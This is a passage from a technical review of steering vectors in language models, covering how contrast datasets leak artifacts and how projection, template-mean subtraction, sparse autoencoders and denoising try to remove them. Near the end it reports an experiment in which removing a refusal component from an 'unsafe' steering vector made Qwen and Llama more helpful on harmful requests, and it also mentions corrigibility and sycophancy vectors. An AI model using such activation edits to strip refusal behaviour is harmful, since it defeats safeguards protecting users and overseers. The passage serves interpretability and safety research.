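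Averaging over several contrasts could help by itself. For three of the nouns, *AutoLexSteer* compared vectors that steer toward the same target from different related words and found cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4. Under the idealized assumptions used earlier for vectors from different datasets, the part these vectors share would make up about 35% of each vector's squared length and about 73% of the squared length of an average of five.

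In the word experiments, averaging five vectors gave a stronger vector but not a more selective one. The score on target sentences rose from 1.28 to 1.46, but the score on unrelated sentences also rose, from 0.18 to 0.23.

### The changed word stays in the vector

The simplest counterfactual pairs change one word in a short sentence. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, use pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Both sentences in a pair have the same length, grammar and subject, but the researchers read the activation at the last token, which is the changed word.

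That activation reflects both the emotion and the identity of the word. If $T$ is the change in emotion and $W$ is everything else that distinguishes "happy" from "sad", every pair gives $T + W$. Adding teachers and coaches to the chefs does not remove $W$, because the same two words appear in every pair. A dataset in which the target answer is always A has the same problem.

A word can have a considerable effect on its own. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a vector built from the label words alone produced most of the steering effect when the answers were those words. Reading the activation at a later token might reduce the word's influence, but attention can still carry it forward. One could also use many words for each side, such as "cheerful", "glad" and "delighted", so that the effects specific to each word average out.

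Zeng and colleagues provide a rough check on how much of the vector comes from something other than the word. They studied models that generate both text and images, and built emotion vectors from text and also from pairs of AI-generated images, edited to show the same person looking happy or sad. In one model, UniAR, the text and image vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.47 in the middle layers. The images do not contain the words "happy" and "sad", so what the vectors share is unlikely to come from the wording.

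If the part common to the text and image vectors has the same share in both, it makes up 47% of each vector's squared length. The rest of the text vector could include the identity of the word, as well as other differences between describing an emotion and showing a face. For size, distance and left versus right, however, the text and image vectors had almost nothing in common.

Vectors from text also changed the emotion in generated images almost as well as vectors from images did. The emotion word itself may still have contributed, because adding something that resembles "happy" to the activations might work like adding the word to the prompt.

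### Side effects that the pairs do not explain

A vector can cause off-target changes in things that are absent from the pairs used to build it. Zeng and colleagues built a vector from formal and colloquial versions of the same sentence, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Adding it while UniAR generated images changed people's clothing and the style of rooms. The pairs differed in wording, so the model itself probably associates formal language with formal dress.

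A vector made from pairs of English and French sentences made images look more French, with ornate, historical buildings, and made people look more feminine. The buildings also suggest that the model associates French with this kind of architecture. The more feminine appearance is harder to interpret, because French marks gender in places where English does not, so the sentence pairs could have differed in gender marking as well as language.

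In another example, Zeng and colleagues built a vector from low- and high-resolution images and used it to steer text. When steered toward low resolution, the model wrote fewer tokens and shorter sentences, and sometimes expressed confusion. Other vectors shortened the text much less, if at all, so general disruption from steering probably doesn't explain the shortening. The data contained only images, so the pairs could not have differed in text length. A change in output length therefore doesn't prove that the pairs differed in length.

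These observations come from sample outputs of one model, so it is unknown how common such associations are. In the study by Ong and colleagues, the vectors that changed the length of replies came from pairs with the same prompt and template on both sides, so sharing a template does not prevent such changes.

### Contrasts within the same question

When a dataset has several answers to each question, researchers can compare answers to the same question without writing new text. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) do this with TruthfulQA in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. For each question, they average the activations over the best answer and subtract the mean for the incorrect answers. They then average these differences over all training questions.

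This gives every question equal weight on both sides. If Kaneko and colleagues pooled all the answers instead, a question with ten incorrect answers would count ten times on the negative side and once on the positive side, and its topic would enter the vector. They say the design reduces the influence of content, which is reasonable, but they do not test it against pooled answers. The design also leaves in the vector any consistent difference between correct and incorrect answers, such as length or caution.

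Sometimes an example has no natural counterpart. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) then matches activations instead of texts, pairing each positive activation with its nearest negative one. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler substitute, which is to subtract the average of the whole dataset from the average of the examples that show the behavior. If a fraction $\pi$ of the dataset shows the behavior, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the averages with and without it, the result is

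$$m_+ - \left[\pi m_+ + (1-\pi)m_-\right] = (1-\pi)(m_+ - m_-).$$

Subtracting the average of all examples from the average of those that show the behavior gives a shorter version of the difference between examples with and without the behavior. It therefore removes what all the examples share, but a topic or format that is more common among examples of the behavior still makes up the same share of the vector.

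## Can an artifact be removed after the vector has been computed?

Researchers can remove an artifact from a finished vector if they know its direction, but this also removes any part of the target behavior that lies along that direction. They may need to do this when they have only a published vector, or when the spurious feature is too hard to vary in the data. Methods that look for the artifact automatically require less knowledge but can mistake it for the target behavior.

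### Subtracting a known direction

Let $\hat u$ be the artifact's direction, scaled to length one. Projection removes everything in $v$ that lies along it:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u.$$

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the answer letter affects only the first, so $\hat u = (1, 0)$. If the target part is $(0, 1)$ and the artifact is $(2, 0)$, their sum, the steering vector, is $(2, 1)$. Because we know the artifact's direction, we can remove it without knowing its length. The vector's dot product with $\hat u$ is 2, so projection subtracts $(2, 0)$ and leaves the target part, $(0, 1)$.

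Now suppose the target part is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which also has length one but leans toward the letter direction. The vector is $(2.6, 0.8)$, and projection leaves $(0, 0.8)$. This removes the letter artifact, but also 36% of the target's squared length. The cosine with the target falls slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80. With this target, projection improves the cosine only if the artifact is longer than about 2.1.

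Projection can weaken a vector if it removes part of the steering signal. Ye and colleagues tested this by taking vectors built from finished answers and deliberately projecting out the direction of the steering signal found just before the response. In Gemma 2 9B, the average success rate of one such set of vectors fell from 28.1% to 20.8%.

The user also has to estimate $\hat u$, usually by subtracting the average activation without the spurious feature from the average with it. This difference can contain its own artifacts. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, 31% of the artifact's length remains after projection.

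With several spurious features, subtracting one direction after another can fail. If two directions overlap, subtracting the second puts some of the first back. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by removing the whole space that the unwanted directions span:

$$v' = (I - P)\,v,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto that space. The directions it removes include one for a placebo, the day of the week. This is a sensible addition, because anything a target vector shares with a placebo vector probably comes from how the prompts were written.

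### Finding the direction without labels

Xenos and colleagues propose a projection that needs no labels for the artifact. It requires examples of several other concepts and assumes that the artifact varies among those examples too. For each concept $c$, they compute a matrix $S_c$ that records how far its activations spread in every direction from the common average. For a target concept $t$, they then form

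$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{others}},$$

where $\overline{S}_{\text{others}}$ is the average matrix for the other concepts and $r$ sets how heavily to penalize what they share. They keep the part of the steering vector that lies along the leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, the directions in which the target's activations spread most relative to the others'.

In the earlier experiment with skewed topics, this projection reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071. The benchmark score rose from 0.306 to 0.543, close to the 0.583 that Xenos and colleagues reached by using labels to delete the topic direction. But the projection would keep a feature that varied only among the target's own examples, because it would look like part of the target.

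The method also did better than the ordinary mean difference on data without a planted artifact. In Gemma 2 9B, the score on the AxBench benchmark was 0.48 for the mean difference, 0.70 for the projected vector with fixed settings, and 0.84 with settings tuned for each concept. A plain instruction in the prompt scored 1.03. We can't tell from the projected vector's gain what the projection removed, since no one had identified the artifacts in that data.

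### When the behavior survives the projection

Steering can still affect a behavior after that behavior's direction has been removed from the vector. In the safety audit, removing the overlap with refusal reduced the average safety change by at most a quarter. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) projected the direction of an untargeted behavior out of the steering vector at every layer, and steering could still induce that behavior, at rates of up to 80%. Overlap between the steering vector and that direction therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, although these rates don't show how much of it the overlap caused.

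Projection can leave an off-target behavior in place because the direction that best separates two sets of examples need not be the direction that changes the model's behavior. Let $g$ again be the direction that raises the off-target behavior fastest. Projection makes $v' \cdot \hat u$ zero, but the change in behavior depends on $v' \cdot g$. If $\hat u = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projected vector $(0, 1)$ still raises the behavior by 0.8 per unit of strength.

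Projection can also overcorrect. In Kuli's speech model, the vectors for anger, happiness and surprise shared a strong direction. Fully removing it changed the cosine between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56. Geometry can account for most of this change. Subtracting the average of three vectors from each one leaves remainders that sum to zero, and three equally long vectors that sum to zero have pairwise cosines of −0.5. The negative cosine is therefore probably weak evidence about how the model represents emotions. Kuli also found that removing the shared direction did not completely fix the mismatch between the requested emotion and the one the speech expressed.

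The vector left after projection may also be of little use. When Gao and colleagues removed the letter-sensitive part of their vectors, the remainder tracked the answer's meaning no more strongly than the whole vector had. Yuan and Vlachos suggest correcting the vector that mostly promoted the word "contradiction" by projecting out the directions the model uses to score output words, but they don't report testing this.

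### Subtracting the average of each template

An older repair subtracts averages from the activations instead of a direction from the vector. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out from a model's activations whether it considers a statement true, without using any labels. They wrote each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two versions differ in which one is true, but also in their last word, and that difference is easy to find. They therefore subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version:

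$$\tilde h_i^{\text{yes}} = h_i^{\text{yes}} - \mu^{\text{yes}}, \qquad \tilde h_i^{\text{no}} = h_i^{\text{no}} - \mu^{\text{no}}.$$

A small model shows why this works. Let $D$ be the constant difference between the two endings and $T$ the contribution of truth, with $c_i = +1$ if the correct answer is "Yes" and $-1$ if it is "No". The difference between the two versions is $D + c_i T$ before the subtraction and

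$$\tilde h_i^{\text{yes}} - \tilde h_i^{\text{no}} = (c_i - \bar c)\,T$$

afterward, where $\bar c$ is the average of the $c_i$. The ending disappears however large its effect was. If every correct answer is "Yes", $c_i$ equals $\bar c$ and truth disappears too, so the method still needs questions of both kinds.

Burns and colleagues then used a method they called contrast-consistent search to find a direction that gives the two versions probabilities that sum to one and lie close to zero or one. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their preference for one answer.

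Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that methods can detect other prominent features instead of the intended one after the ending is removed. They used movie reviews with "positive" and "negative" as the two endings, and added the same random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both versions of each review. Contrast-consistent search and two standard methods, PCA and clustering, then identified the review's sentiment no better than chance. PCA and clustering sorted the reviews by the random word instead, as did contrast-consistent search in many of its 50 runs.

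In a more realistic test, the prompt stated what a character named Alice thought of the review, and the methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the methods may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the ending. They also proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, not just truth, can perfectly satisfy the search's two conditions if the probability is one for the version that matches the feature and zero for the other.

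Both versions of a review contain the same added word, so the word's own contribution should cancel. "Banana" probably succeeds because the ending affects the activation differently before "Banana" than before "Shed". The effect of the ending is then $D + b_i E$, where $b_i$ is $+1$ for one word and $-1$ for the other. Subtracting the averages removes $D$ but leaves $c_i T + b_i E$, and an unsupervised method will find $E$ if it is larger than $T$.

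A mean-difference vector is less vulnerable because it uses labels. Researchers can reverse the sign of each pair whose correct answer is "No" before averaging, and $b_i E$ then averages out if the random words are unrelated to the answers. Classifiers trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But the averages remove only what is constant within each template, so a feature that tends to accompany the target behavior also stays in a labeled vector.

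*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step to the subtraction to remove other prominent features. If the clusters coincide with "Banana" and "Shed", subtracting each cluster's own average removes $E$ along with $D$. But if the clusters follow the target, the same step would remove much of the target.

### Reading a vector with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each activation as a weighted sum of a few feature directions from a dictionary of thousands, with weights that are never negative. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a style.

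Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that running a steering vector through a sparse autoencoder gives a misleading list of features, which is a problem for anyone using the list to look for artifacts. They worked with a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B, and suspected that it might contain features related to computer science and language modeling, because every question in the dataset is about changing a language model.

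Most of the list came from the autoencoder. The two strongest features had activations of 95.0 and 36.3 for the steering vector, and nearly the same, 89.1 and 35.9, for a vector of zeros. The autoencoder adds a fixed amount to each feature to offset components that every normal model activation contains. The subtraction used to compute a steering vector removes those components. The vector is also much shorter than a normal activation, but lengthening it does not restore them.

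The autoencoder also cannot represent negative amounts of a feature. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should contain negative amounts of them. The autoencoder gives them a value of zero instead, and it can also activate an unrelated feature that points the opposite way. One feature that was rarely active on either set of prompts appeared in the list because it had a cosine of −0.82 with a feature typical of the negative prompts.

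Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the activations of each side separately and then subtracting one list of features from the other. This would avoid both problems, but they leave testing it to future work. Even an accurate list would only help the user find candidates, and someone would still have to decide which features belong to corrigibility.

### What denoising counts as noise

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, also decompose the individual activations instead of the finished vector. They give each feature a score for how well it separates the positive examples from the negative ones:

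$$s = \frac{|\bar a_+ - \bar a_-|}{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2},$$

where $\bar a_+$ and $\bar a_-$ are the feature's average strengths on the two sides and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are its variances. They multiply the highest-scoring features by a factor of 10 to 100, leave the others unchanged, rebuild the activations and compute the mean difference from those.

Noise here means any feature that doesn't separate the two sides well. This includes random differences between pairs, which more data would also reduce, but not artifacts. If the target answer is always A, a feature for the letter A separates the sides perfectly and gets one of the highest scores, so the method would amplify it. This kind of denoising is safe only after the researcher has balanced the data.

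The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of replies with the intended behavior.

| Concept | Llama 3.1 8B, mean difference | Llama 3.1 8B, denoised | Gemma 2 2B, mean difference | Gemma 2 2B, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Positive product reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
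| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Denoising added 6.7 points on average in Llama and 1 point in Gemma. Each test had 50 prompts, so one reply is worth 2 points and most of these gains amount to three replies or fewer. For Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of how many features to amplify and by what factor. If they chose the best combination on the same 50 prompts, some of the gain is luck. In vectors built with a classifier, amplifying the low-scoring features instead generally made steering worse. This suggests the high-scoring features matter for steering, but an artifact could be among them.

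### Matching activations and separating the differences

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, combine matching with a small autoencoder of their own:

1. Collect the activation at every response token in a positive and a negative dataset.
2. Pair each positive activation with the negative one closest to it in angle, and subtract.
3. Train an autoencoder with only 16 features on these differences.
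4. Steer the model with each feature's direction and have a language model describe how the replies change.

Training the autoencoder on differences avoids the mismatch that Mayne and colleagues found, because its inputs are then the same kind of vector it was trained on. The autoencoder can also learn a separate direction for a component that is stronger on the negative side.

Matching each positive activation to the closest negative one assumes that the two share incidental features. In effect, it gives more weight to the negative examples that most resemble the positive ones. This can reduce a difference in topic if some negative examples share the positive examples' topic. But if every positive reply is long and every negative one is short, even the closest match is short, so the difference in length remains.

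Hiramatsu and colleagues tested the method in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two contrasts: medical questions against ordinary instructions, and unsafe replies against safe ones. In the medical contrast, some components concerned diseases and cell signaling, while others concerned style. One of the style components made the model frame any topic in terms of research studies, and another mainly made it use the word "patients". Someone who wanted a vector for medical knowledge could reasonably consider both to be artifacts.

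The components' effects were also more consistent from one instruction to the next than the whole vector's in seven of eight comparisons. Part of this advantage comes from the selection of components, since individual differences chosen at random and put through the same selection were also more consistent than the whole vector in five of seven cases. But only 13 of those random candidates passed the selection, compared with 36 from the autoencoder.

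The unsafe vector gave the clearest evidence that removing a component can help. The vector hardly made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, and some of its components promoted refusing or calling the request illegal. The researchers projected out one such component and scored the replies from 0 to 1 on how much they helped with harmful requests.

| Model and layer | No steering | Whole vector | Refusing component removed |
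|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start reproduced the large effect at Qwen's layer 13 and the smaller one at Llama's layer 15. The later layers showed little or no gain in either run. Removing a component found with singular value decomposition, a standard alternative to the autoencoder, raised the score at Qwen's layer 13 only to 0.107, so the result depends on how the component is found. A useful further control would be to remove a component unrelated to refusal.

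Anyone who uses this method to look for artifacts should change its selection step. For the main analysis, the researchers discarded components that the judges considered irrelevant to the positive dataset, which could easily include an artifact such as reply length. They also warn that the 16 components miss some of the concepts in the data and vary with the random start.

### Repairing the vector or improving the data

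| Method | What the user must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Which feature to balance | New or rearranged examples |
| Projection | The artifact's direction | Examples that isolate the feature, and possibly part of the target |
| Template averages | Which template each prompt uses | Very little, given the original activations |
| Projection using other concepts | Which concepts share the artifact | Data for those concepts, and tuning |
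| Autoencoder denoising | Nothing about the artifact, which it may amplify | A trained autoencoder and a search over settings |
| Matching and separating | How to recognize the artifact in a list of components | Thousands of examples and many calls to a judging model |

Projection takes almost no computing, but it often saves less work than it seems to, compared with improving the data. To estimate the direction for the answer letter, for instance, a researcher needs prompts in which the letter changes and the behavior does not. Showing each question with its answers in both orders supplies such prompts, but averaging over the two orders already gives a balanced vector, without deleting the part of the target that lies along the letter direction.

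In the topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues, a vector computed from skewed data and then corrected by projection worked as well as one computed from data with a natural mix of topics. The conditions were favorable, however, because the researchers had deliberately introduced the artifact and had accurate topic labels.

Projection is most useful when the feature is easy to isolate in other texts but hard to vary in the target data. Sentiment may be one such feature. A researcher could estimate its direction from product reviews and remove it from a conscientiousness vector, without writing positive descriptions of careless people.
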